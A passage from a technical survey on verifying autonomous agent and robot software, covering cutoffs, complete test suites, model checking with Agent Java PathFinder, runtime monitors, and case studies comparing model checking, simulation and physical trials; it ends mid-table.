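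Most mutations change one place in the program, so their effects often resemble the mistake in the bottom plan. The mutation experiments therefore provide much more evidence about such faults than about rare combinations. BDI agents may well have more rare combinations than a search tree does, because their plans interleave and each failure leads to another attempt, but none of these experiments measured how many more.

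### When a few agents are enough

Some systems made of many similar agents have a cutoff, a group size such that any property that holds for every group up to that size also holds for every larger group. A bounded search up to the cutoff can then prove the property for groups of any size, at least in the model.

Consider a fleet of identical robots that share one charger. A flag shows whether the charger is free, and two robots must never charge at the same time. Each robot can take three steps:

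- Look: if the flag says "free", the robot becomes ready to charge.
- Plug in: a ready robot starts charging and sets the flag to "taken".
- Unplug: a charging robot stops and sets the flag to "free".

Two robots are enough to find any violation. If a run with any number of robots breaks the rule, there is a first moment when two robots, A and B, are both charging. We can end the run there and delete every step the other robots took. Until that moment, at most one robot was charging at a time, so the flag read "free" exactly when the charger was free. Whenever A or B saw "free", it would have seen the same without the other robots. The remaining steps are therefore a possible run of A and B alone, and it ends in the same violation.

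A search with one robot finds nothing wrong, but a search with two finds that both can look before either plugs in, and both then plug in. The developer can fix this by making looking and plugging in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The two-robot system then has only three states: nobody is charging, A is charging, or B is charging. None breaks the rule, and the same argument extends the result to a fleet of any size.

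A small change to the program can raise the cutoff. Suppose a robot that finds the main charger taken goes to a spare socket without checking whether another robot is using it. Two robots never collide, because while one is at the spare socket, the other finds the main charger free. With three robots, one can take the main charger while the other two both go to the spare socket and collide. The earlier argument fails here because deleting the robot at the main charger also removes the reason the others went to the spare socket.

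Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio developed methods that find cutoffs automatically for several classes of multi-agent system, including for properties about what the agents know. The agents must be copies of a limited number of templates, each with finitely many states. The methods check for a particular match between the agents' behaviour and their environment's, which plays a similar role to the argument about the flag. The methods cannot always find a cutoff, because verifying a system for any number of agents is undecidable in general.

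A cutoff limits only the number of agents, not the size of the floor, the amount of rubbish or the largest integer a robot can store. It also applies to the code only if the code follows the model. For example, if the real robots read the flag over a network with a delay, looking and plugging in are two separate steps again.

### Test suites that are provably complete

Testing can prove a running program correct if the developer already knows enough about it, including a limit on its number of states. Suppose the specification is a machine with n states, and the program behaves like a machine with at most m states. In each state, both respond to every input in a fixed way, and the tester can reliably return the program to its starting state. If the program differs from the specification, some sequence of at most m + n − 1 inputs reveals the difference. A program that responds as specified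 to every sequence of m + n − 1 inputs is therefore correct.

In the 1970s, M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently found a method that needs less testing. Its tests reach every state of the specification and apply each input there, followed by further inputs that identify the state the program has ended up in.

A robot's gripper makes a small example. It accepts two commands and reports whether it has carried them out:

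| State | Pick up | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | "Done", becomes loaded | "Refused", stays empty |
| Loaded | "Refused", stays loaded | "Done", becomes empty |

The command to pick up identifies the state, because the gripper reports "done" if it was empty and "refused" if it was loaded. If the real gripper program has no more than two states, three tests are enough:

1. Drop, pick up. The correct reports are refused, done.
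2. Pick up three times. The correct reports are done, refused, refused.
3. Pick up, drop, pick up. The correct reports are done, done, done.

Any two-state program that passes all three tests is correct for command sequences of every length. Three passing tests would normally justify a much weaker conclusion, and the difference is due entirely to the assumption about the number of states.

Suppose the program has a hidden third state, which it enters after dropping something. In this state it wrongly reports "done" if it is told to drop again, but otherwise it behaves as if it were empty. It passes all three tests because none of them includes two drops in a row after a pick up. Allowing for one extra state requires six tests, one of which, pick up, drop, drop, pick up, exposes the fault. For the gripper, each further state doubles the number of tests, so k extra states require 3 × 2ᵏ tests,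 which is 3,072 for ten extra states and over three million for twenty.

A program that counts its movements in a 32-bit integer can have billions of states, so a complete test suite of this kind is impractical if the count can affect the program's behaviour. X-machines partly solve this problem by separating the states from the data. Each transition runs a function that can read and change a memory, which might store the weight the gripper is holding. Mike Holcombe and Florentin Ipate showed how to build a complete test suite for how these functions are combined.

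Their result assumes that each function is correct on its own, that the tester can trigger every function whatever the memory contains, and that the output shows which function has run. For the gripper, the suite could establish that the program adds to the weight when it picks something up and never when it refuses. It would not reveal that the addition overflows, so the developer would have to check the addition separately, by proof or by tests near the largest integer.

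The number of states in a BDI agent is hard to limit because an agent that retries has to remember which plans have failed. With ten plans for one goal, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of failed plans. If the specification describes the goal but leaves out this memory, the program may have about a thousand more states than the specification, and the number of tests could double with each extra state. The developer can include the memory in the specification, which brings n closer to m, but must then specify how the agent retries as well as what it should achieve.

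## Model checking the agent's own code in an assumed environment

A test suite can be complete only if the number of states is limited, because the tester sees only the program's outputs. A model checker that runs the program can also read its memory, including the record of which plans have failed, and can recognise a state it has already explored. Such tools exist for BDI agents, but they still need a model of the program's environment.

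### How Agent Java PathFinder works

In *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems* (2014), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used one such tool, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), to check programs for a rescue robot, a satellite and a car.

A check involves three layers of software. The programmer writes the agent in a BDI language such as Gwendolen. An interpreter written in Java reads that program and carries out the agent's cycle, and the interpreter itself runs on Java PathFinder's modified Java virtual machine. The same setup works for other agent languages if somebody writes an interpreter for them in Java. The tool's public distribution, mcapl, includes one for GOAL.

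Java PathFinder is a virtual machine that explores a program's alternative runs, whereas an ordinary virtual machine follows only one. It saves the program's state wherever the run could continue in more than one way, for example where the program draws a random number. It follows one option, then returns to the saved state and follows the others. It does not explore the same state twice, so it can finish checking a program that runs forever, as long as the program has finitely many states.

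The developer states the property in temporal logic, with extra operators for what is in the agent's memory. For an agent a and a fact or action f:

- B_a f means that f follows from a's beliefs.
- G_a f means that f is one of a's goals.
- I_a f means that f is one of a's goals and a has selected a plan for it.
- A_a f means that the last action to change the environment was f, and a took it.
- P(f) means that f is currently among the perceptions the environment supplies.

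For example, □(A_car accelerate → B_car safe) requires that the car accelerate only when it believes it is safe to do so. AJPF checks a property in three steps:

1. It translates the opposite of the property into an automaton, a small machine that reads a run state by state and accepts it if the run breaks the property.
2. It runs the automaton alongside the program, so that each combined state consists of a state of the program and a state of the automaton.
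3. It searches the combined states for a run that the automaton accepts. If there is none, the property holds.

Unlike a test, AJPF can also refute an "eventually" property by finding a loop that the program can repeat forever without the desired event happening. It detects the loop when the program returns to an earlier state.

Java PathFinder also carries out the real Java instructions, so it can reveal an integer overflow if the search reaches a large enough sum.

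### Replacing the world with every possible perception

AJPF can explore only Java programs, but an agent's surroundings include sensors, software in other languages and the physical world. The developer therefore writes a Java program to simulate them. In Dennis and colleagues' version, this program randomly includes or omits each relevant perception after every action. Since Java PathFinder tries every random outcome, it checks the agent against every sequence of these perceptions.

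Louise Dennis gives an example in a later paper, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*. A robot has one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow a path if it believes there is one. It may perceive an obstacle, a path, both or neither. If the path-following plan has the higher priority, the robot keeps going when it perceives both. According to Dennis, AJPF typically finds errors like this, where the programmer has not worked out what should happen when several events coincide.

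With n perceptions, there are 2ⁿ combinations at every step. A cruise control with four perceptions has 16, and a rover with eight has 256. Many combinations may be impossible in practice, so some errors AJPF finds may be false alarms. For example, it checks cases where the driver is braking and accelerating at once. Dennis and colleagues point out that an error found in such a case may still be real, since a faulty sensor could report both actions.

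The random environment also leaves some cases out. To limit the search, Dennis and colleagues treated the agent's reasoning as instantaneous and changed its perceptions only when it acted, so the search would miss any error that occurs only when a perception changes between two actions. They also read the code that turns sensor data into beliefs and listed the possible perceptions by hand, so AJPF would not check any perception they overlooked.

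### A satellite program that had already been through testing

The satellite program controlled one member of a group flying in formation in low Earth orbit. It had to move the satellite into position, keep it there and cope with broken thrusters. The satellite had thrusters in the x, y and z directions, with two fuel lines for each, so the agent could switch lines after a leak.

The developers had not written the program with verification in mind. They had tested it in simulation, using a "gremlin" agent to cause hardware failures at chosen points. They had also tested it on satellite hardware in a laboratory, where they pushed the satellites off course by hand. Model checking then found situations the plans did not handle. In one, the agent learned of a broken thruster after it had already aborted its manoeuvre. In another, a thruster broke again after a successful repair. The developers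 added plans for these cases.

Both errors depend on a combination of events, and the experiments with planted faults provide little evidence about errors of that kind. The satellite example shows that model checking can find such errors in a program that people have already tested. Dennis and colleagues do not report how many tests the developers ran, so it is unclear how much more testing would have been needed to find the two errors.

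The simplest check concerned a satellite whose thrusters never fail:

(E₁ ∧ E₂) → ◇B maintaining(middle)

E₁ is the assumption that whenever the agent asks for a route to the middle of the formation, it eventually believes it has one. E₂ is the assumption that whenever it follows the route, it eventually believes it is in position. If both hold, the agent must eventually believe that it is maintaining its position. Other checks allowed thrusters to break:

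| Thrusters that may break | What the agent must eventually believe | Possible perceptions | Combinations per step | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | It is maintaining its position | 2 | 4 | 33 | 12 s |
| x, always repairable | It is maintaining its position | 4 | 16 | 2,754 | 9 min 4 s |
| x, y and z | It is maintaining its position or has a broken thruster | 8 | 256 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

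The longest check covered only about 3.5 states per second on a laptop. Java PathFinder has to carry out a real program's many low-level instructions to get from one state to the next, and a slow interpreter adds to the time. For the rescue robot, enlarging the grid from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 increased the number of states from 52 to 187 but the time from 31 seconds to 14 minutes, mainly because the interpreter was slow to work out which squares the robot had not yet searched.

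Putting the assumptions in the property shows what the result depends on, but each assumption makes the automaton larger. With repair assumptions for all three thrusters, the automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time, so the second check covers only x.

The satellite's belief about its position must be correct for these results to show that it actually reaches its place. For the cruise control, Dennis and colleagues could use an existing proof to connect the agent's decisions to what happens on the road. Loos and colleagues had proved that cars following certain rules do not collide, given limits on braking and reaction time. AJPF took about seven minutes and 7,127 states to show that the agent followed one of these rules, accelerating only when it believed this was safe. The two results can be combined only if the software correctly calculates whether accelerating is safe.

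### Using one description of the environment twice

In the satellite checks, AJPF still explored runs that violated the assumptions, although such runs could not break the property. Excluding those runs from the simulated environment shortens the search, but a false assumption can then hide a fault. To deal with this risk, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, use the same description of the environment to restrict it during model checking and to define what a runtime monitor should expect while the agent is operating.

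The developer writes the description in a small language with three main kinds of rule:

- A "when" rule allows one belief only while another is present or absent. For example, the car may believe that the driver is accelerating only while it believes it is safe.
- A "before" rule requires one belief or action to come before another belief. A rover's wheels must be ready before it can believe that it has completed a movement.
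- A "cause" rule states the result of an action. Telling the rover's mast to open causes the rover to believe that the mast is open.

A compiler turns these rules into a trace expression, which defines the sequences of events that may occur. The events are the agent's actions and the appearance or removal of its beliefs. The rule about the mast looks roughly like this:

W = (other : W) ∨ (open : R)

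R = (up : W)

The colon means "followed by", and ∨ means "or". The event "open" is the command to the mast, "up" is the appearance of the belief that the mast is open, and "other" is any other event relevant to the rule. In state W, "other" leaves the state unchanged, while "open" leads to R. In R, only "up" is acceptable. Trace expressions can also interleave sequences in any order, or require a sequence to satisfy several rules at once. Without rules, the description allows every combination of beliefs, as in Dennis and colleagues' random environment.

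For model checking, the compiler translates the trace expression into a Java environment that chooses at random among the sets of beliefs the rules allow. For monitoring, a separate program tracks the current state, such as W or R, and updates it after each event. If the current state does not allow an event, the program reports a breach.

Ferrando and colleagues tried this on a car's cruise control and a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity. For the car, they checked that once it has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. The rover patrolled four points, and the property they checked described how its mast and arm should change between the first two.

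| Program | Assumptions | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | None | 7,378 | 12 min 7 s |
| Cruise control | Two | 2,947 | 4 min 33 s |
| Rover | None | Ran out of memory | – |
| Rover | Nine | 10,438 | 51 s |

The assumptions cut the time needed to check the cruise control by more than half, and without them the rover check could not finish. But one assumption about the car seems wrong, because it requires the driver to accelerate before the car can reach the speed limit, although the program is meant to accelerate by itself. AJPF therefore left out journeys on which the cruise control reached the limit before the driver had touched the accelerator. The monitor would report a breach on such a journey, and the developer could then correct the assumption.

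*Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar experiment that shows what can happen when drivers do not behave as assumed. The original cruise control would not let the driver accelerate when it was unsafe. The researchers removed this restriction because many people think a car should not override its driver. The changed program failed when checked without assumptions, since a driver who keeps accelerating can prevent the car from ever braking. It passed when the researchers assumed that drivers accelerate only when it is safe.

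Comparing these two checks follows the spirit of Winikoff's proposal, although his grid does not include such a comparison. The program and property stay the same and only the environment changes, so the different results show that the property depends on how people drive. In a motorway simulator, a driver who accelerated in unsafe conditions could make the verified program crash the car. The monitor reported the breach when the unsafe acceleration began.

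### What the monitor can miss

The monitor adds little to running time or memory use. On average it took about 0.5 milliseconds to process an event for the car and 0.68 for the rover, with no increase over runs of up to 500 events. These measurements come from a modern PC processor, so they do not establish how fast the monitor would run on a real rover's computer.

A more serious limitation is that the monitor has access only to the agent's beliefs and actions, not to the world. If a faulty sensor leads the car to believe it is safe when another car is too close, the driver can accelerate without violating the rule, and the monitor reports nothing. It can detect inconsistencies between beliefs, but not false beliefs that are consistent with each other.

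A warning may also come late. When Ferrando and colleagues made the rover's mast fail to open in simulation, the monitor reported a breach only once the rover began its next action without the expected belief. This delay may not matter much for a mast, but it could if a car's brakes failed.

Like a test, a monitor cannot refute an "eventually" property. It could never report a breach of the assumption that the satellite's agent eventually believes it has a route after asking for one. The developer would have to add a time limit to the assumption and repeat the model checking with the new version.

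A breach can also be harmless. Suppose a driver is accelerating safely when another car cuts in. The belief that it is safe disappears while the driver is still accelerating, so the monitor reports a breach before the driver has had time to react. The Java environment chooses a complete set of beliefs after each action, so it can remove "safe" and "driver accelerates" together, whereas the monitor receives the changes one at a time and accepts them in only one order. Ferrando and colleagues leave to future work a proof that the environment they generate behaves exactly as the trace expression specifies.

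The monitor only reports breaches, and its report did not prevent the simulated crash, so something else has to respond. *Verifying autonomous systems* mentions recording the breach for later analysis, handing control to a person or entering a fail-safe mode.

### How nearly this fills the empty cell

AJPF comes close to complete coverage of running code, but only for the part of the system that makes decisions. It checks the plans the agent will use, in every order of events the simulated environment allows and for runs of any length. As *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* notes, this checking happens before the agent is in use, so it does not slow the agent down.

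AJPF partly checks the interpreter, since both the interpreter and the agent run inside Java PathFinder. If a bug in the interpreter makes the agent choose the wrong plan, AJPF can find the resulting error, provided that the agent later runs on the same interpreter. But the properties usually refer to beliefs, which the interpreter creates. If the interpreter ignored a report of an obstacle, the agent would still satisfy the property "if it believes there is an obstacle, it stops". Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the interpreter adds sensor information to the agent's beliefs correctly and at suitable times. A property can test this assumption by using the operator P to refer to perceptions directly, but it cannot test whether the sensor was right.

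The checks also do not cover every possible case. In the single-satellite checks, the agent always headed for the middle of a line, although the program allowed seven positions in the formations. The rescue robot's grid had a fixed size, so for values like these the checks are only bounded searches.

AJPF's property language cannot express time limits, which matter when vehicles move at speed. Researchers therefore used UPPAAL, a model checker for timed systems, to check how long a car takes to join a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow one another automatically. Their UPPAAL model of the agent left out many details of the program, including how it handles unexpected events, and they checked the code separately with AJPF. The timing claims therefore still depend on how closely the model matches the code.

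Researchers still use AJPF on small, critical parts of a system. In *Safe-ROS* (2025), it checks a BDI agent that performs a safety function for a robot. For agents built on language models, some developers instead extract a model automatically from the program. *Agentproof* (2026) does this for workflows, which set out the steps an agent can take and their order. Writing a SPIN model by hand takes about 60 lines for an email-sorting workflow with only eight steps. Longer tasks remain difficult. None of the studies surveyed in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) applied model checking to realistic tasks with hundreds of actions.

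## Robot case studies comparing model checking, simulation and physical trials

AJPF checks a robot's decisions only against the events that its simulated environment includes. To find what such models omit, some researchers have applied model checking, simulation and physical trials to the same robot task and compared the results. Webster, Western and colleagues (2019) call this corroborative verification and validation in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. When two techniques give different results for a requirement, the developers look for a mistake in the models, the requirement or the tools. They correct it and repeat the checks until the results agree, or until they run out of time or money.

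### Handing over a table leg

Webster and colleagues studied BERT 2, a humanoid robot that helps a person assemble a table. The person asks for a leg, and the robot picks one up, holds it out and says that it is ready. The person answers, looks at the leg and pulls gently. The robot then uses its sensors to check that the person is looking at the leg (gaze), is pulling on it (pressure) and has a hand on it (location). If all three conditions hold within a time limit, the robot should let go, and otherwise it should keep hold of the leg.

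The main requirement was a success rate of at least 95 percent for use in a factory, or 60 percent for a research laboratory. Webster and colleagues chose a rate because a simple pass or fail can hide large differences between techniques. They measured it in three ways:

- **Model checking.** PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates how likely a model is to satisfy a property. The model had about 300 lines. It assumed that the person always behaved correctly, and the researchers guessed that each sensor was right 95 percent of the time.
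- **Simulation.** The robot's real control code ran with a simulated body, simulated sensors and a simulated person.
- **Physical trials.** Ten volunteers each attempted ten handovers with the real robot, after practising until they had succeeded three times in a row. Eight of them had worked or studied in robotics.

| Evidence, in order | Success rate |
|---|---|
| First PRISM model | 99.9995% |
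| First simulator, 100 runs | 80% |
| Real robot, 100 handovers | 88% |
| Tuned simulator, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| Corrected PRISM model | 88.0% |

The first simulator and the first model disagreed because the simulated robot dropped the leg in a fifth of the runs, while the model did not allow for drops. When the researchers had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times, it dropped the leg three times. Drops were therefore a real problem that the model had left out, but the simulator had made them too frequent.

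Of the 12 failures in the trials with volunteers, two were drops, seven occurred because the pressure sensor missed a gentle pull, and three occurred because the robot lost track of the leg's location. The first simulator overestimated drops and reproduced neither sensor problem. These errors partly cancelled out, so its success rate was only eight points below the real robot's 88 percent. Correcting the drops alone would have raised the simulated rate to about 98 percent, which is further from the real one.

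Webster and colleagues therefore tuned the simulator to each type of failure. They gave objects more realistic weights and materials, and made the simulated tracking lose the leg in 3.1 percent of readings. By trial and error, they also reduced the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1, until the pressure sensor failed about as often as in the physical trials.

They corrected the PRISM model in steps:

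| Version of the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Guessed sensor accuracy | 99.9995% |
| Measured sensor failure rates | 99.9995% |
| One reading per sensor in each handover | 90.0% |
| 2% chance of dropping the leg | 88.2% |
| 0.2% chance of a software crash | 88.0% |

The number of readings made the most difference. The trials had measured the sensor failure rate per handover, but the model applied it to every reading. The modelled robot could keep taking readings for up to 100 seconds, so it nearly always succeeded. These steps follow Winikoff's rule of changing one thing at a time, although they compare versions of one model rather than two techniques.

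### How much the agreement shows

Moving from PRISM to the simulator changed the coverage, the level of detail and the behaviour of the sensors all at once, and the researchers also rewrote the simulator's test for success so that it would count drops. They could still explain why the results disagreed because they could see the leg fall. Fewer things differed between the simulator and the real robot, since both ran the same control code.

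The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Webster and colleagues fitted both the simulator and the model to the same 100 handovers. The model had 15,623 states, but its answer is just the product of four success rates:

(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.880

The first three factors come from the trials, so the result was bound to be close to 88 percent. Tuning the model on some volunteers and predicting the results of others would have been a fairer test. The first five volunteers succeeded in 86 percent of their handovers and the last five in 90 percent.

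Webster and colleagues summarise the three final figures as 87.9 percent, plus or minus 0.1. That margin describes how closely the figures agree. The uncertainty about the robot's success rate is much larger, since 88 successes in 100 independent attempts give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 80 to 93 percent. That interval is still narrow enough to conclude that the robot meets the laboratory's requirement but not the factory's. The physical trials support this conclusion on their own, and the researchers acknowledge that trials alone would have given a similar rate.

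Simulation revealed a new problem in one of the 500 runs, when the control software crashed because it could not connect to the motion planner in time. If the real robot crashes equally often, a trial of 100 handovers would miss the problem about 82 percent of the time. The 500 simulated runs took less than ten hours. However, the simulation could have overloaded the computer and caused the crash, so it may never happen on the real robot.

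### One requirement with three meanings

Webster and colleagues also checked other requirements, without correcting the models any further. The table shows how often the robot met five of them.

| Requirement | Real robot | Simulation | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the leg if the person is not ready | Not tested | 53 of 53 | 100% |
| Hand over the leg if the person is ready | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 88.0% |
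| Decide within a time limit | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 100% |
| Start at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | Not modelled |
| Stay below 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | 90 of 90 | Not tested | Not modelled |

The results for the second requirement differ because "ready" had different meanings. In the trials, the researchers judged by observation whether the person was ready. In the simulation, "ready" meant that the sensors reported the person as ready, so a sensor failure could never cause a violation. The 446 successes therefore show only that the control code responded correctly to its sensors.

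The results for the first requirement, which concerns safety, provide almost no evidence about a person who is not ready, even though they look perfect. Every volunteer was ready, and readiness was also assumed in the PRISM model and the simulation. In nearly all of the simulation's 53 cases, the robot must therefore have kept the leg because a sensor failed to detect that the person was ready. This counted as a success for the first requirement, but in the physical trials the same behaviour counted as a failure of the second. To test the first requirement properly, the researchers would have needed people to look away or let go.

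The result for starting speed is more convincing. The real robot broke the limit in 20 of 98 tests and the simulated one in 63 of 500, although nobody had tuned the simulator to match this figure. (The paper's text gives 78 violations for the real robot, but its table lists 78 passes.) For speed close to a person, the only evidence is the 90 physical tests. By the 3/n rule, these tests are compatible with violations in up to about 3 percent of handovers.

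### Choosing tests with automata and BDI agents

*Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) compares three ways of generating tests, such as those in which the person is not ready. The comparison covers a longer version of the BERT 2 task, in which the person can ask for up to four legs, and a home-care robot that shares a flat with a small dog. Each robot's control program was about 265 lines of ordinary Python, and BDI agents were used only to generate tests.

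Each test was a script for what happens around the simulated robot, mainly what the person does:

- **Timed automata** are state machines with clocks. The researchers wrote properties such as "the robot reaches a specified location within a minute", and a model checker found a run that satisfied each one. They removed the robot's part of the run and used the rest as a script.
- **BDI agents** represented the robot, the person and the sensors. Another agent sent them beliefs that triggered their plans, and the recorded actions became a script. The table task had 38 possible beliefs, giving 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) combinations, so the researchers chose which ones to explore.
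- **Random generation** put the person's possible actions together in random sequences.

Araiza-Illan and colleagues ran 160 tests per method for the table task. The BDI tests quickly reached the highest code coverage of any method, executing up to 92 percent of the code. For the home-care robot, with 50 tests per method, the BDI tests again had the highest coverage, at 86 percent. The researchers also sorted the possible interactions in the table task into 14 groups. Both model-based methods covered all 14, and random tests covered 11.

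The violation counts are more mixed. This table shows how many tests violated each requirement in the table task, out of the tests that checked it.

| Requirement | Random | Timed automata | BDI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide within a time limit | 4 of 23 | 50 of 87 | 16 of 61 |
| Release the leg if the sensors indicate readiness | 0 of 3 | 10 of 45 | 5 of 36 |
| Keep the leg if they do not | 0 of 24 | 0 of 97 | 2 of 65 |
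| Do not close the hand when the person is too near | 31 of 64 | 2 of 130 | 4 of 83 |

Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that BDI agents were the most effective, because only their tests violated the requirement to keep the leg. This requirement is important, but it was violated only twice, which is weak evidence. If the two violations had fallen at random among the 186 tests that checked the requirement, both would have been in the BDI group about 12 percent of the time. Timed automata produced more violations of the first two requirements. Random tests covered the fewest interactions but produced by far the most violations of the safety requirement about the hand.

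The two methods also differed in more than the type of model. The BDI method produced 131 different scripts and the automata 91, and the researchers aimed the BDI scripts at a wider range of situations. A cleaner experiment would have used the same situations and the same number of scripts for both methods.

The study measures effort, which few others do. A roboticist with similar training in both tools took about 6 hours to build the BDI models for the table task and 3 hours for the home-care robot, compared with 10.5 and 5.5 hours for the automata.

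### A swarm in a cloakroom

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines a robot swarm at four levels of detail: an abstract model of the whole swarm, a simple simulation, a realistic simulation and real robots. Five robots move around a cloakroom at random, look for carriers that hold people's belongings and take them to a deposit area. No robot may enter a red zone by the fire exit, and no more than one may enter the amber zone around it.

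The abstract model counts how many robots are in each of six states, such as searching or avoiding an obstacle, instead of tracking each robot. Five robots have 6⁵ = 7,776 possible combinations of states but only 252 possible sets of counts, and the difference grows with the size of the swarm.

The evidence at every level showed that the swarm breaks the fire-exit rule, but the amounts differed. These are average times per 200-second trial:

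| | A robot in the red zone | More than one in the amber zone | One in the amber zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic simulation, 10 trials | 46 s | 11 s | 31 s |
| Real robots, 5 trials | 73 s | 44 s | 80 s |

In the simple simulation, which the researchers ran 1,000 times, a robot was in the red zone at 14 of 200 time steps, equivalent to 14 seconds. A developer relying on this simulation would have underestimated the problem about fivefold, and running it more often would not have helped.

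The cause of these differences is unclear. The two simulations differ in their physics, their sensor noise and the robots' control programs. Carriers also disappear after delivery in the simple simulation, but stay in the way in the realistic one. The real robots ran the same code as the realistic simulation, so fewer factors could explain the difference between those two. However, the tracking cameras sometimes lost sight of a robot under a carrier, in one case for almost 23 seconds. There were only five physical trials, and Abeywickrama and colleagues report the averages but not how much the trials varied, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

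Model checking adds less here than it would with a model based on the robots' design, because the researchers built their PRISM models from averaged simulation data. PRISM's result that a robot is in the red zone at 46 of 200 steps therefore reproduces the simulation's 46 seconds. Even an exhaustive search of such a model cannot reveal a type of event that never occurred in the simulations.

The analysis still led to changes in the design. It showed that robots in the simple simulation spent more time avoiding obstacles than working, so they could stay busy without making progress. The researchers planned to add random time limits to prevent this. The verification engineers also noticed that simulated robots went straight from picking up a carrier to searching for another, so the designers added a separate drop-off state. To protect the fire exit, the researchers suggested a radio beacon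 that tells robots to stay away, but had not yet tested it.

### Matching a model to the code

In the swarm study, *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025) passed corrections both ways between the model and the simulated code. They first modelled several robots that share a floor, then wrote matching control code and ran it in simulation. In simulation, robots took inefficient routes or turned away from obstacles too early. The researchers corrected the code, made the same changes to the model, and adjusted the model's level of detail until it behaved like the code in selected scenarios.

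Agreement in those scenarios is weak evidence, for the same reason as with BERT 2. Repeated simulations provide more persuasive evidence because they confirmed the model checker's predictions, including rare safety problems that ordinary simulation can miss. The study did not use physical robots, so it cannot show whether the simulation was realistic.

Physical trials can introduce further differences from simulation. *ROVER* (2025) describes trials of a small wheeled robot before and after its developers used verification to improve its control policy. To fit the robot into an indoor space, they shrank the course to a quarter of its size and halved the robot's speed. The robot turned more often than in simulation, but the cause is unclear because the course size, speed and hardware had all changed. The comparison between the two policies is fairer because both ran on the same small course.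 Both reached the goal, and the improved policy took a smoother path.

### What a control group would add

These studies show that researchers can compare the techniques on real robots, and that doing so exposes mistakes in models, simulators and requirements. They do not show how common such mistakes are. The researchers chose the tasks themselves, and Webster and colleagues deliberately chose a simple one. Kerstin Eder worked on the handover, test-generation and swarm studies, so the studies are not fully independent of one another.

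The studies also do not show that combining techniques saves time or money. Webster and colleagues suggest that it does, because cheap methods can guide the use of expensive ones, but no other team tested BERT 2 on the same budget using only physical trials. A controlled experiment could plant faults in a robot's software, then have some teams combine the techniques while others use only simulation and trials. It would compare the number of faults each team found per hour, and would need many teams because engineers differ in skill.

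### Keeping the evidence up to date

Even good evidence applies only to the version of the robot that the developers checked. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for keeping that evidence up to date. It uses an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to its evidence. At design time, developers check models and build the argument. While the robot operates, monitors check the assumptions, and a violated assumption reopens the claims that depend on it. After a software update, developers work out which claims the change affects and repeat the checks for those claims, taking into account the checks' cost and importance for safety.

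So far, the researchers have carried out only the design phase, for an illustrative nuclear inspection robot. The robot should slow down when radiation reaches a warning level and stop at a critical level. The researchers used one model checker to check the control logic and PRISM to calculate the risks. Whenever a developer saves a change to the PRISM properties, a tool runs PRISM again and rewrites the argument.

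This keeps the argument consistent with the formulas, but a formula can still fail to match the claim. One claim is that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. The formula given for it is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 ∧ sw = 1)]

Here rad = 1 means warning-level radiation and sw = 1 means Caution mode. The formula requires only that the two eventually occur together. A robot would pass if it ignored the first warning but responded to the second, and would fail if it never encountered warning-level radiation. A closer match is G (rad = 1 → F sw ≥ 1), where sw ≥ 1 also allows the stricter emergency mode. Rewriting the argument automatically would repeat the original mistake in every new version.

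### Layers for certification

Regulators face a similar problem, because they write most rules for people, who use common sense to interpret them. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi, Winikoff and colleagues, 2020) suggests dividing an autonomous system into three layers.

- **Reactions** are low-level control, such as an autopilot.
- **Rules** cover normal situations, as the rules of the air do for pilots.
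- **Principles** guide the system in exceptional situations, where breaking a rule may be justified. For example, a car might cross to the wrong side of the road to pass an obstacle, if the other lane is clear.

Developers can then use different techniques for different layers. In *Model-Based Policy Synthesis and Test-Case Generation for Autonomous Systems*, Gu and Enoiu similarly use model checking to guarantee that a vehicle's plan is correct, and generate tests for the controller that carries it out. A real vehicle cannot follow a planned path exactly, so the tests check whether it strays too far.

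*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* also sets out what regulators would need to specify, including the rules a system must obey, the things it must never do (even those too obvious to mention to a person) and how much work it must handle. Without a minimum workload, an air traffic control system could prevent every conflict by grounding all aircraft. Likewise, BERT 2 could avoid handing a table leg to a person who was not ready by never letting go of one, but the required success rate rules this out.

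## Deployed software and the gap between specification and code

Each of the robot studies compared models with code on one fairly small task. Most of the larger-scale evidence about the step from model to code comes from databases, cloud storage and access control, and hardly any of it concerns agent software. Much of it still applies to agents. These systems do many things at once, and machines or networks can fail partway through a task, so, like BDI agents, they have far more possible runs than anyone can test. Their results are easier to judge, though, because a storage system is right if it returns what somebody stored, whereas an agent's tester also has to check whether its beliefs about a room or a person were true.

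### Where proved systems still fail

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that come close to filling the empty cell in Winikoff's grid. All three keep copies of data on several machines. Their developers had proved properties of the running code, and software had checked every step of the proofs. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

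| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
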